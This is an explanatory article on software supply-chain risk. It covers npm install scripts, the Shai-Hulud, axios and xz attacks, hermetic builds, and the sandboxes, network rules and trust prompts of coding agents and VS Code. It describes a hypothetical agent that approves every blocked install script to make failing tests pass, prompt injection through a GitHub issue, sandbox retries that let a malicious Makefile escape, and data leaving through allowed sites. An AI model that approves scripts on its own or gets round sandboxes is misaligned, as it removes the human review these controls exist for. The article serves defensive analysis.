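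*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) measured how common install scripts were in June 2021. They appeared in 2.2% of 1.49 million packages in the npm registry, the central store from which npm downloads, and in 93.9% of 3,635 packages that npm had identified as malicious. The researchers could read the malicious command in 485 cases. It sent user data to an outside server in 344 of these, and downloaded and ran another program in 115.

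The 93.9% covers only malicious packages that npm had caught, and reviewers who look at install scripts will catch more of the attacks that use them. Ordinary packages with install scripts outnumbered the known malicious ones by almost ten to one, so a script alone is weak evidence of an attack. Most sizeable projects probably depend on at least one package with an install script. If scripts occurred at random in 2.2% of packages, a project with 100 dependencies would have about an 89% chance of including one. Turning off every script would therefore have caused trouble for many projects.

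### The 2016 warning

In January 2016, Sam Saccone sent npm a working demonstration of a worm, a malicious program that spreads by copying itself. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, made the problem public that March. CERT/CC's *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016) sets out how the worm would spread:

1. The attacker persuades the owner of a package to install an infected one.
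2. The infected package uses the owner's saved npm login to publish a new package with an install script that runs the worm.
3. The worm adds the new package as a dependency to everything else the owner publishes.
4. It releases new versions of all those packages and numbers them as bug fixes. Many projects accept bug-fix versions automatically, so they run the worm at their next installation.

npm answered within a week that the feature worked as intended. It later told CERT/CC that it had weighed security against usefulness and decided to keep the scripts. Any weaker measure, it argued, would mean guessing what a given script would do, which it compared to the halting problem, a famous result about the limits of predicting what programs will do. npm planned to stop all publishing if a worm appeared and then remove the infected versions. npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability* advised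 users who didn't trust a package to install it with the option `--ignore-scripts`. It also warned that a malicious package could still do harm once a program imported it.

The halting problem is a good argument against filtering scripts, but it doesn't apply to switching them off by default, which doesn't require predicting what a script will do. npm's case for leaving them on therefore rested on convenience. Snyk's *How to prevent malicious packages* (2016) called the problem an insecure default rather than a vulnerability. *Defeating the npm worm* (2016) criticised npm for changing no default settings and leaving users to protect themselves.

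npm also described install scripts as intrinsic to many package managers, but some had managed without them. Composer, the package manager for PHP, runs only the scripts of the main project, and downloading a Go module runs no code, according to a comparison on blog.stephane-robert.info. Its author had almost never seen `--ignore-scripts` in use on production systems.

One reason may be that the option turns off every script, including those of the developer's own project. A team that needs one package to compile native code has to find another way to build it. The option also didn't stop a package installed from a Git repository from running an attacker's program. The package could include an `.npmrc` file, which holds npm settings, and use it to replace the Git program with the attacker's, which npm then ran, as GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally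 available* (2026) explains.

### Shai-Hulud and axios

Shai-Hulud, a worm much like Saccone's, appeared in September 2025. It ran from a `postinstall` script and searched the machine with TruffleHog, a legitimate tool for finding exposed passwords and keys. According to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, the worm then logged in to npm as its victim and published infected versions of other packages. It put its code directly into those packages, whereas Saccone's worm would have added a dependency.

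The Shai-Hulud worm reached more than 500 packages, even though npm had planned in 2016 to halt a worm by stopping publication. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) again advised users to install with `--ignore-scripts` where feasible.

A second version followed in November and used `preinstall`, so it ran before installation finished. mnemonic's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 supply chain campaign rapidly spreading through npm packages and GitHub* (2025) counted about 700 compromised packages or versions and more than 25,000 GitHub repositories containing stolen data.

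In March 2026, attackers took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript web request library with more than 100 million downloads a week. They published versions with an extra dependency that axios never imported. Its only purpose was to run a `postinstall` script, which installed a program that let them control the victim's computer remotely. The attack shows that install scripts add risk even for people who would have run axios anyway, because with scripts off, the extra package would never have run.

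### How the default changed

npm received a proposal to block dependency scripts in 2021. A common objection was that too many packages needed them to compile native code. By 2026 this objection had lost much of its force, because popular packages such as esbuild and sharp had begun to publish ready-made versions for each operating system and processor. npm can select the right one without running a script.

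Other JavaScript package managers had already changed their defaults or started with safer ones:

| Package manager | Dependency scripts off by default since | Which scripts can still run |
|---|---|---|
| Yarn | 2020 (version 2) | Those of packages the project allows individually |
| Bun | Its first support for installing packages | Those of about 400 packages Bun trusts, and any in the project's `trustedDependencies` list |
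| Deno | Its first support for npm packages | Those of packages allowed with `--allow-scripts` |
| pnpm | 7 January 2025 (version 10) | Those of packages in the project's `allowBuilds` list |
| npm | 8 July 2026 (version 12) | Those of packages in the project's `allowScripts` list |

Bun's built-in list spares users some approvals, but if an attacker takes over a package on it, every Bun user is exposed. npm 12 has no such list, and GitHub (2026) announced in June that it also blocks automatic node-gyp builds and the `prepare` scripts of dependencies from Git repositories or local links. By default, npm 12 doesn't fetch dependencies from Git repositories or from other web addresses outside the registry. The Git restriction closes the hole in `--ignore-scripts`.

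A developer allows a package's install scripts by running `npm approve-scripts`, which writes an entry to `allowScripts` in `package.json`. By default the entry covers only the installed version, so a new release needs a new approval. An entry can also forbid a package's scripts, and `npm approve-scripts` does not override that entry.

npm's designers also had to stop a malicious package from borrowing a trusted name. npm lets a project install one package under another's name, and the registry doesn't check that the name inside a package matches the name on its listing. If npm compared the allowlist with either of those names, an attacker could pass off a harmful package as an approved one. npm 12's design therefore uses the package's identity in the lockfile, which npm records when it decides what to download.

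### What broke, and what attackers did next

Packages that compile native code or download a large program during installation were the most likely to break. Chainguard's *How to Prepare for and Migrate to npm v12* lists sharp, bcrypt and better-sqlite3 among them, along with tools for testing web pages such as Cypress and Playwright. The failure can be confusing because, as ApostropheCMS warns its users, the installation still succeeds. The package's compiled part is missing, but the error may not appear until a program tries to use it. Approving the script afterwards doesn't build the missing part, so the developer also has to run `npm rebuild`.

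The block on outside web addresses caused a different problem for users of JSR, another JavaScript registry. JSR supplies its packages to npm from its own address, so npm 12 treats them as remote downloads. *npm 12 stops running your dependencies' code* reports that a project with JSR packages among its transitive dependencies had to allow all remote downloads. That would have undone the new protection, so its author decided to move packages to the npm registry.

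Attackers still use install scripts. On 4 August 2026, a worm that used a `preinstall` script hit keyv and other popular packages, Raj (2026) reports in *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads*. Microsoft counted more than 400 affected packages. npm 12 was less than a month old at the time. It protects only the machines where it is installed, so a laptop or build server with npm 11 still runs the scripts.

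Other attackers have put their code where npm 12 doesn't block it. Importing a JavaScript package immediately runs any code outside the package's functions, and Checkmarx expected attackers to exploit this. A week after npm 12 came out, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on AsyncAPI packages that ran on import, so `--ignore-scripts` had no effect. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reported another case in September.

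These cases don't prove that npm 12 caused a shift. Even in 2021, about 6% of the malicious packages that Zahan and colleagues counted had no install script, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count since the change.

If an attacker moves the malicious code to the import stage, it may run later or not at all. Build servers that only compile and bundle a project may never import the package, and a package installed because of a typo does nothing until some program uses it. The delay gives a developer time to notice the mistake and remove the package. It helps an agent less, because an agent setting up a project will often install the packages and start the tests, which import them, within seconds.

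### A cloned project brings its own allowlist

npm reads `allowScripts` only from the `package.json` of the main project, so a dependency can't approve itself. In a fresh clone, though, the repository's author wrote that file. The author of a malicious repository can add a harmful package as a dependency and approve its scripts in advance, and npm 12 will run them without asking the person who cloned it.

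npm 12 still runs the main project's own `preinstall`, `install`, `postinstall` and `prepare` scripts when someone types `npm install` in its folder, so an attacker who controls the project doesn't need a dependency to run code. npm's design document justifies this by describing these scripts as "under the developer's direct control", which isn't true when the project is a stranger's repository. npm 12 therefore does little to protect a developer from an untrusted project, although it does protect a trusted project from its dependencies.

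A developer's personal settings may not protect them. In npm's design, the allowlist in a project's `package.json` overrides the one in the user's own configuration, and npm doesn't combine the two. A user who allows scripts from only two packages would get the repository's list instead. The design also puts the `dangerously-allow-all-scripts` setting in `.npmrc`, a file that a repository can include.

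The old `--ignore-scripts` option is therefore still useful for an unfamiliar clone. It turns off scripts in both the main project and its dependencies, regardless of the allowlist. Adding `--allow-git=none` also covers the Git problem. With both options, a developer or agent can download the packages and inspect them before running any of the project's code. The protection ends when they run `npm test` or `npm start`, which npm treats as explicit requests to run the project.

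### Waiting before installing a new release

A package manager can also refuse very new versions. Security companies and other users often discover a malicious release within hours or days, so someone who waits may never download it. The delay helps against both install scripts and code that runs on import, and the user doesn't have to judge either.

pnpm 11, released on 28 April 2026, by default ignores versions less than 24 hours old. npm has had a similar setting, `min-release-age`, since February 2026, but leaves it off. In its advice on the August worm, Microsoft recommended that developers turn it on and also update to npm 12.

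npm removed the malicious axios versions within about three hours, so a one-day delay would have kept them out. It might not have been enough for the second Shai-Hulud worm. According to mnemonic, the first infected versions appeared on 21 November 2025 and the first public report came on 24 November. Someone with a 24-hour delay could have installed one of the earliest versions on 22 or 23 November. indexed-btree had recorded millions of downloads before its removal, which suggests that a short delay would have done little against it, though attackers can inflate download counts.

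Waiting also postpones security fixes. Developers can exempt a package when they need an urgent update, but an exempted package loses the protection, and an attacker may have published the update. The method also relies on others examining new releases during the wait. Automated scanners can do this without installing the package on a working machine, so the method doesn't require some users to be compromised first.

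A release delay has no effect on a cloned repository's own files. They don't come from the registry, and an attacker can change them a minute before someone clones the project.

### An agent that can approve scripts

Suppose an agent sets up a legitimate project that needs a native package but has no allowlist entry for it. `npm install` succeeds on npm 12, but the tests then fail because the compiled part of the package is missing. When the agent checks the installation output, it finds a list of the packages whose scripts npm skipped and, in the version of the warning that Checkmarx quotes, the command for approving them. For an agent whose task is to make the tests pass, the obvious next step is to approve the scripts.

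Approval would usually be the right fix, since most install scripts are harmless. But npm 12 blocks scripts so that someone can decide whether each package should be allowed to run code. If the agent approves whatever is missing, nobody makes that decision, and the new default adds two commands to the setup but little security. Even if the harness asks for confirmation, the user may not object, because the approval looks like an ordinary repair to a failing build.

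Common advice can make this worse. A migration guide by Pinggy recommends moving a project to npm 12 with the option `--all`, which approves every package with an unreviewed script at once. An agent that searches the web for the error may find that guide and follow it, approving any malicious package along with the rest. ApostropheCMS advises users to approve packages without tying the approval to a version, which saves work after updates but would also let a hijacked later release run its script without a new approval.

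*npm 12 stops running your dependencies' code* describes the allowlist as the real security control because teams save it in the repository, where colleagues can see and question a new approval. If an agent approves a package and rebuilds it, that review may come too late for the machine the agent is using, because the script has already run there. A colleague who reads the change later can protect only the build servers and the rest of the team.

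Forbidding a package in the allowlist doesn't reliably block its scripts either. `npm approve-scripts` doesn't override the entry, but an agent that can edit `package.json` can change it directly. npm's strict mode stops the installation if any script is unreviewed, which exposes the problem early. But npm can't distinguish an agent's entries from a person's, so an agent's approval also satisfies strict mode.

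A harness could ask a person separately about any command or edit that changes `allowScripts`. The question should name the package and explain what its script does. To find this out, the agent can read the script and the files it runs before asking. npm's designers left open whether the approval command should display the script's contents.

Socket's *allow-scripts-bot* describes a tool, built by an AI agent, that automates part of this review. It sorts install scripts into safe and suspicious, writes approvals for the safe ones and leaves the others blocked until a person has looked at them. This leaves people fewer scripts to review, but a malicious script that the tool classifies as safe will run without anyone having read it.

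A sandbox limits the damage from a wrong approval and also covers the main project's own scripts, which npm 12 runs without requiring approval. It has to stay in place while the tests run, because they import the packages the agent just installed.

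## Build scripts, hermetic builds and installation without a network

npm could turn install scripts off by default because most of its packages work without them. Many other projects need a build script, code that runs on the developer's machine to compile or package the software, and without it there is nothing to install. Some build systems therefore let the script run but restrict what it can reach. The makers of coding agents have adopted parts of this approach, though they apply the restrictions at a different stage.

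### Code that has to run

Python packages come in two main forms. A wheel is a ready-made archive that pip, Python's package manager, only has to unpack. A source distribution needs building, and in many projects the instructions are in `setup.py`, an ordinary Python program that pip runs with the user's permissions. A developer can tell pip to accept only wheels, but a freshly cloned project rarely contains one, so `pip install .` has to build the project.

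Cargo, Rust's package manager, compiles and runs a package's `build.rs` file before it compiles the package itself. Package authors use this file to find system libraries or generate code. Rust packages can also contain procedural macros, which are functions that the compiler runs to generate more code. Build scripts and procedural macros run even during `cargo check`, which looks for errors without producing a finished program. Cargo has no equivalent of npm's `--ignore-scripts`.

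A Makefile lists the shell commands that build each part of a project. The command `make -n` prints them without running them, but a Makefile can also contain commands that `make` runs while it is still reading the file, and `-n` doesn't stop those. Gradle, which is common in Java and Android projects, uses build files that are themselves programs, so even listing a project's tasks runs the author's code. An agent that uses either tool to inspect a project before building it can therefore run hostile code by accident.

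### The xz backdoor

Most Linux systems include XZ Utils, a set of compression tools with a library called liblzma. In February and March 2024, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan, who had contributed to the project for more than two years, released two versions with a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in late March while investigating a slowdown in logins over SSH, the usual way to control a server remotely.

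Linux distributions often build software from a release archive, which the maintainers upload for each version. These archives commonly contain generated build files that aren't in the public repository, so a difference between the two doesn't look suspicious. One build file in the xz archives had extra lines, which started the attack:

1. During the build, the extra lines extracted a script from what looked like a damaged file for testing the decompressor.
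2. The script checked whether it was part of a Debian or RPM package build on 64-bit x86 Linux, and otherwise did nothing.
3. It extracted compiled code from a second test file and added it to liblzma.
4. On some distributions the SSH server indirectly loads liblzma. There, the backdoor let anyone with a particular private key run commands on the server.

Both test files were in the public repository, but they did nothing without the altered build file. A reviewer who read only the repository would have missed the trigger. An agent could make the same mistake if it inspected a project's repository and then installed the release archive.

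Confining a build protects the machine it runs on from a malicious build script, but it would not have kept the backdoor out of the library, because the attack needed no network connection during the build and no files from elsewhere on the machine.

### How Nix confines a build

A hermetic build can read only its declared inputs and has no network access while it runs. Nix, a package manager used mostly on Linux, comes close to this in its default Linux setup. It builds a package in four steps:

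1. The packager writes a description, which Nix calls a derivation, that lists the source code, tools and other packages the build needs.
2. Nix downloads the sources. As Nix's *Advanced Attributes* explains, a derivation that downloads something must declare a hash of the result in advance. It can use the network, but it fails if the result doesn't match the hash.
3. Nix starts the build script with the user's environment variables cleared. The script sees its declared dependencies, a temporary build folder, a few private system folders and any paths the user has added. On Linux it also has a private network with no route to the outside.
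4. Nix saves the result in its store, the folder where it keeps all packages.

This order separates downloading from building. The download step can contact a server, but it has to produce a file that the packager has already identified. The project's build script can then do anything with that file, but it has no network access.

The Nix documentation describes the sandbox as a way to prevent undeclared dependencies, such as a build that works only because the developer has some tool installed. The sandbox also protects against malicious scripts, but some defaults favour convenience over security. It is on by default only on Linux, so Mac users have to turn it on. If the Linux kernel doesn't permit the sandbox, Nix by default builds without it.

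Derivations that download files with a declared hash run without network isolation, so their code can contact services on the developer's machine or company network, as well as the public internet.

The risk is greater when the attacker writes the project's Nix files. Nix has to evaluate these files before it builds anything, and the build sandbox doesn't cover that evaluation. Two settings restrict which files the evaluator can read, but both are off by default. A hostile Nix file could read a private key during evaluation and pass it to a derivation declared as a download, which gives the derivation network access. The hash check would run only after the key had been sent. Projects in Nix's newer "flake" format prevent the file from reading the key in the first place, because Nix normally evaluates them in its stricter mode. The sandbox therefore gives better protection when someone the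 user trusts has packaged the software than when a stranger's repository supplies its own Nix files.

### Bazel, Debian and SLSA

Bazel, Google's open-source build system, also requires projects to declare their inputs. It runs each build step, such as compiling one file, in a folder that contains only the inputs for that step. On Linux, its sandbox normally stops the step from writing elsewhere. But it has long left the rest of the disk readable and the network open unless the user or project chooses stricter options, so a malicious step could open a private key by its full path and send it over the network. These defaults suit Bazel's main purpose, to get the same output from the same inputs so that it can safely reuse earlier results. The code that fetches a Bazel project's dependencies runs outside the sandbox.

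Debian, a Linux distribution, added a rule on offline building to its packaging policy. The change, prepared by Allombert (2015), forbids the standard build commands of packages in the main archive from attempting network access. One developer objected at first, but dropped the objection after a discussion about rebuilding the archive and agreed to treat special cases as exceptions to the rule.

Developers soon disagreed about the rule's purpose. Willis (2016) describes a dispute over python-asyncssh, a package whose tests attempted a DNS lookup, which asks a server for the network address behind a name. One developer thought the rule should cover only network activity that changes the result of a build. Another recalled, in a message that LWN published, that the rule was also meant to prevent leaks. On that view, even a failed lookup matters, because it sends the name to an outside server,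 and a script can hide stolen data in the name. The policy now lets a build contact services that it started on the same machine.

A rule alone doesn't stop a malicious package, but most of Debian's build machines also have no network access. This protects Debian's infrastructure and the packages it distributes, but someone who downloads the source and builds it on a laptop has to arrange similar protection.

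SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for grading how far people can trust the way a package was produced. Its 2021 draft required isolated builds, which run free of influence from other builds, at level 3. At level 4, it also required builds to be hermetic, meaning that they declare all their inputs in advance and run without a network. Version 1.0, from 2023, dropped level 4 and the hermetic requirement with it. Its top build level still requires isolation, so one build must not be able to tamper with another or leave something behind that affects the next. A package can therefore reach that level even if its build script had open internet access.

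Under SLSA, a package should also come with a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and build system produced it. If distributions had accepted only xz archives that a known build system had produced from the public repository, the attacker would have had to put the altered build file in that repository, where others might have noticed it.

### The same script in two builds

Suppose a project's build script searches the home folder for private keys, sends them to an outside server and adds a line to the shell's startup file so that a malicious program starts at every login. One developer installs the project normally on a laptop. Another builds it on Linux using Nix, with the sandbox on and Nix files from a packager they trust.

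| | Ordinary install | Nix build |
|---|---|---|
| What the script can read | Any file the developer's account can open, and the environment variables | The source, declared dependencies, its build folder and any paths the user has added |
| What it can contact | Any server the laptop can reach, including internal company servers | Nothing outside the sandbox |
| What it can change | Any file the developer's account can write, including the startup file and other projects | Its temporary build folder and the package it produces |

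In the ordinary install, all three parts of the attack succeed. In the Nix build, the search finds nothing. As *the build sandbox* explains, the variable that normally gives the home folder's location points to a folder that doesn't exist. The connection also fails, and there is no startup file to change.

The script can still write malicious code into the package, and that code can steal the same keys when the developer runs the finished program from a normal terminal. As with npm packages that attack on import, the delay helps only developers who abandon the project before running the program. Developers can also lose the sandbox's protection earlier without noticing, because `nix-shell`, which opens a terminal with the project's tools available, runs any startup commands in the project's Nix file outside the sandbox.

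A declared hash shows that a download is the same file the packager recorded, not that the file is safe. The backdoored xz archive would have matched the hash recorded for it.

Legitimate software often fails in the sandbox for the same reasons the attack does. Its build may try to download a dependency with curl or save a file in the home folder. *The build sandbox* treats such failures as useful because they expose dependencies that the packager forgot to declare. But they also make it laborious to move an existing project to this kind of build, and many projects never make the move.

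### Building offline without Nix

A developer can follow the same order with ordinary tools by downloading the dependencies without running project code, disconnecting from the network, and then building. npm supports this with `--ignore-scripts` and `npm rebuild`. For Rust, `cargo fetch` downloads packages without running their build scripts.

`cargo build --offline` stops Cargo from using the network, but a `build.rs` script can still connect. The developer has to cut the connection some other way, for example by building in a container (a confined environment with its own files) that has no network. With Python, even `pip download` may run a source package's build code to find its dependencies, so the developer also needs to restrict pip to wheels. The download then fails if a dependency isn't available as a wheel.

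Some install scripts download a large program, so they fail in an offline build. The developer can download the program separately and check it, but turning the network back on for the whole build is easier, and an agent may propose that.

### Setup phases in cloud agents

Several coding agents can work on a server instead of the developer's computer. They usually install a project's dependencies before the model starts, and two of the three main products then tighten network access:

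| Cloud agent | Network during setup | Network while the model works |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Full internet access | None by default |
| Copilot | GitHub's agent firewall doesn't apply | A list of allowed sites by default |
| Claude Code | The level set for the environment, by default a list of allowed sites | The same level |

Nix cuts off network access before a project's build script runs. Codex and Copilot cut off or restrict it after setup, so the scripts of every package installed during setup can run with wider access. The later restriction protects users if the model follows a prompt injection, but it doesn't protect them from a malicious install script that runs during setup.

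According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs setup in a container that OpenAI manages. Setup can use any secrets the user has configured, such as a password for a private package registry, and Codex removes them before the model starts. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example of an attack that fails with the network off. A user asks Codex to fix a bug from a GitHub issue, and the issue contains an instruction to run a command that secretly sends the latest commit to an outside server.

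A malicious install script that runs during setup can access both the secrets and the network. The secrets may also remain available after setup if a script saves them in a file, such as a package manager's settings file.

Copilot's setup steps come from a file in the repository. GitHub runs them before Copilot starts, and only if the file is on the default branch, so a stranger can't change them just by opening a pull request. But someone who copies a malicious project to their own account also copies its setup file. According to GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*, Copilot can also find and install dependencies by trial and error, but this is slow and unreliable. A setup file is more dependable, but the firewall doesn't cover dependencies installed this way.

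According to GitHub, the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not MCP servers, and sophisticated attacks may bypass it. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that an organisation can set the firewall for all its repositories, though by default each repository still has its own setting.

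In Claude Code's cloud version, the user writes the setup script in the environment's settings. Anthropic runs it with administrator rights on a new virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The same network setting applies during setup and the later work, so if the user turns network access off entirely, installations from package registries fail.

Claude Code treats secrets in almost the opposite way to Codex. The setup script can't read the environment variables that a user configures, but any command Claude runs later can. If Claude installs a project's dependencies during a task, a hostile install script can therefore read them too. Anthropic advises users not to put secrets in these variables and offers "network secrets" instead. A proxy outside the virtual machine adds these secrets to requests for chosen sites, so code inside the machine never sees them.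 A malicious program can still use a secret by sending its own requests to those sites, but it can't copy the secret for use elsewhere.

Not every vendor restricts the network. Cursor gives its cloud agents internet access by default, and OpenAI does the same in the hosted environments it offers to developers who build their own agents.

### Sandboxes on the developer's machine

On a laptop there is usually no separate setup phase. The agent runs `pip install .` or `make` in the middle of its work, so any protection has to come from a sandbox around those commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that Claude Code's sandbox also restricts the scripts and programs that a command starts. The limits therefore apply to build scripts even if neither the user nor the model can predict what `make` will run.

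Codex runs commands in a local sandbox by default. They can't use the network, and they can write only to the project and temporary folders. Inside the project, they can't change the `.git` folder or the folders where Codex looks for its settings. Codex asks the user before it runs a command that needs the network. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, that also lets users stop commands from reading particular files, such as the SSH keys in the home folder.

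Claude Code's local sandbox is off by default and runs on Windows only through WSL2, Microsoft's way of running Linux inside Windows. When on, it limits writing in much the same way as OpenAI's sandbox but lets commands read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials, unless the user blocks them. It allows no websites at first, and in the ordinary mode Claude Code prompts the user about each new one. A hostile build script could therefore read a private key but couldn't send it anywhere until the user allowed a site it could use. Users are most likely to allow a site during installation, when legitimate packages also need the network.

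Claude Code has a narrower option in its "auto" mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions. The agent lists the sites each command needs, and the second model reviews the list with the command. Permission to connect to those sites ends when the command finishes. This resembles the declared downloads in Nix, but Claude Code checks only where the command connects, while Nix checks the downloaded file.

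Legitimate builds often fail inside a sandbox, so Claude Code lets the agent retry a failed command outside it. In the normal interactive mode, the user has to approve the retry unless a saved rule already allows the command. If a developer has allowed all `make` commands to avoid repeated prompts, a malicious Makefile could get out of the sandbox just by failing the first time. Users can turn these retries off. If the sandbox fails to start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, as Nix does, but users can set it to stop instead. Agent sandboxes have also had bugs that let code escape.

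Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Hooks and local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access, so a project's configuration can run code without the restrictions that apply to its build scripts. To restrict these too, Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code in a container or similar sandbox. VS Code's security guide warns that local sandbox settings don't necessarily apply in the cloud, so a developer who uses both a laptop and a cloud agent has to check the settings for each.

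### When the allowed site carries the data out

A list of allowed sites gives much weaker protection than having no network. Claude Code's default cloud list includes every address under amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent storage. A malicious script that can't reach the attacker's own server could therefore upload stolen files to storage the attacker rents there.

Attackers can also send stolen data through sites that developers need. The second Shai-Hulud worm published its stolen data in GitHub repositories, and github.com is on the list of common dependency sites that Codex users can choose to allow. Anthropic warns that allowing a site as broad as github.com can let data leak out. It also says that Claude Code's local sandbox normally uses the site name supplied by a program to decide whether to allow a connection, so a program may be able to disguise its real destination.

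Codex users can limit the agent to web requests that normally only fetch information. This blocks the upload in OpenAI's example, which uses a request type meant for sending data. A fetch request can still carry a short secret in its URL, if the attacker can see the requests that the allowed site receives.

An internal package registry would be a better choice for an organisation that can run one. If the agent can reach only that registry, it can install approved packages without a connection to any site where a stranger can collect data. The registry also has to refuse uploads from the agent's environment, or limit who can read them.

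### Disposable environments

A cloud agent runs in a temporary virtual machine or container, so a hostile build script can't read keys or change startup files on the developer's laptop. This is much safer than an ordinary local install, and it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack. The script can still reach whatever the developer has put in that environment, including private source code.

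Changes made to other services can also outlast the environment. Claude Code's cloud version keeps the user's real GitHub token outside the virtual machine, and a proxy uses it for the session. The proxy blocks branch deletion and limits GitHub API access to the repositories attached to the session, but it doesn't limit which branches a push can update. Unless the user has protected the main branch on GitHub, malicious code might push a change to it that remains after the virtual machine is gone.

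To save time, Anthropic keeps a copy of the disk if a setup script finishes within about five minutes, and starts later sessions from that copy. It rebuilds the copy after roughly seven days, or sooner if the user changes the script or the allowed sites. A malicious package that the script installs could therefore be present in every new session for about a week, even if the registry removes it within hours. SLSA's isolation rule is meant to prevent this sort of carry-over between builds.

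Companies that run Copilot's agent on their own machines have to make those machines disposable themselves. GitHub recommends using each machine for a single job and then discarding it. GitHub's firewall doesn't work on self-hosted machines, so the companies also need their own network controls.

Developers can also use containers on a laptop, but this can encourage them to turn off other protections. Codex's own sandbox may not work inside a container, and OpenAI's documentation then suggests running Codex without it and relying on the container. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex login, and advises using this setup only with trusted repositories. For a stranger's project, a safer choice is an environment with no secrets and no access to other repositories, which the developer deletes after the first build and test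 run.

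## Workspace Trust in VS Code and the trust prompts of coding agents

Code editors have mostly relied on asking users whether they trust a repository before anything runs, rather than on a sandbox, which limits what the repository's code can do once it runs. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has had such a trust prompt since 2021, and several coding agents now have their own.

### From many prompts to one

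Besides editing text, VS Code starts compilers, debuggers and linters (tools that check code for mistakes), and a project can influence which programs it starts. *Workspace Trust* (Dias, 2021) explains the VS Code team's thinking and gives examples. A small edit to a project can make the editor load a malicious linter from the project's own folder instead of the one installed on the machine. A task that VS Code runs before debugging can include a command that has nothing to do with the build.

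Before 2021, the VS Code team added a separate prompt for each risk. The extension for Jupyter notebooks, which mix text with runnable code, warned users that a notebook could run JavaScript. The extension for ESLint, a JavaScript linter, needed a dialog that blocked the window, because ESLint ran as soon as the project loaded.

Dias called this approach "a losing battle". Each newly discovered risk needed another prompt, and users had to answer several slightly different questions about the same project. None of the answers applied to the project as a whole.

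VS Code 1.57 introduced Workspace Trust, which replaced these prompts with one decision for each folder. Extensions can check that decision, so they don't need their own warnings. The feature was a precaution, since according to Dias nobody had yet carried out an attack through VS Code.

### What Restricted Mode turns off

An untrusted folder opens in Restricted Mode, where the user can still read and edit files. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* lists six features that this mode disables or limits:

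| Feature | In Restricted Mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | Off | An agent may read any file, and the file may contain a prompt injection |
| Terminal | Off by default | A shell can automatically run code from the folder where it starts |
| Tasks | VS Code neither runs nor lists them | A task can run any script, and everyone who clones the project gets its tasks |
| Debugging | Off | Starting a debugger runs programs |
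| Workspace settings | VS Code ignores the risky ones | A setting can contain the path to a malicious program |
| Extensions | Off or limited, unless the author has declared them safe for this mode | An extension may run a program that the project's settings choose |

Turning agents off closes both routes from a repository through an agent, but it also prevents a developer from asking VS Code's agent to check an unfamiliar project for malicious code. They have to read the project themselves, use another tool, or trust the folder first.

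Restricted Mode cannot stop a malicious extension that the user has already installed, because the extension can ignore it. VS Code also automatically trusts some environments, including GitHub Codespaces and running Docker containers, on the assumption that the user already trusts them.

### A notice, a dialog and a banner

In the team's first design, VS Code opened new folders in Restricted Mode without interrupting the user. It marked this with a small icon and displayed a notification only when a feature needed trust. In testing, people didn't see the icon and ignored the notification, and few granted trust. Dias describes user studies in which people thought they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix it.

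The team therefore switched to a modal dialog, which appeared as soon as someone opened a new folder and blocked the editor until they answered. To make it appear less often, the team added a checkbox for trusting the parent folder, since many developers keep all their projects in one place.

Dias published no figures from these tests, which mostly measured convenience. People who overlooked the notification were confused, but the project's code still couldn't run automatically. The dialog solved this confusion by prompting everyone to decide immediately, before they had seen any files.

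Dias had already turned the dialog off on one of their machines. New folders there opened in Restricted Mode with a banner across the top, and Dias trusted them individually when necessary. Five years later, this became the default for everyone in version 1.126, released on 24 June 2026. According to the release notes, users can now browse the code safely and trust the folder when they are ready (Visual Studio Code, 2026). Anyone who prefers the dialog can turn it back on.

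The same release removed a "Trust Parent" button from the page where users manage trust. It looked just like the "Trust" button beside it, so people could easily click it by mistake and trust far more than they meant to. Users can still trust a parent folder by adding its path to a list.

The new default resembles the design that failed in 2021, though a banner is harder to miss than an icon. Microsoft hasn't said how people respond to it. Agents are off until the user trusts the folder, so the many developers who now open a project to use an agent have a reason to click "Trust" straight away. But someone who only wants to look at a project no longer has to answer a trust prompt first.

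### What one yes covers

VS Code asks whether the user trusts the code's authors because it cannot determine whether the code is malicious. Dias argues that the user usually knows whether the code came from an employer, a friend or a stranger.

This works only if the authors are who they seem to be and nobody has interfered with their work. The axios attackers had taken over a maintainer's account, and the xz attacker was a maintainer. A developer who said they trusted either project's authors would have answered sensibly but would not have been protected.

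The user's answer to the trust prompt applies to the folder and everything inside it. VS Code stores the answer by the folder's location on disk, so it remains valid when the contents change. The folder stays trusted even if a colleague's update adds a malicious task, or if a developer checks out a stranger's branch there to review a pull request.

Microsoft's documentation suggests keeping trusted projects in one parent folder and unfamiliar ones in another. Dias does the same. The arrangement fails if someone clones a stranger's project into the trusted folder, because the project then opens as trusted, without a banner. An agent can easily make this mistake. If it clones an example project into its current workspace, the copy inherits the workspace's trust.

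### The dispute over automatic tasks

A VS Code task can be set to run whenever someone opens the project's folder. On 20 January 2026, the software company Jamf reported that attackers were using such tasks in malicious repositories, often presented as part of a job application. Once the victim trusted the folder, VS Code ran the task. On a Mac, the task downloaded JavaScript with curl and piped it into Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The malicious code could keep running after the victim closed VS Code.

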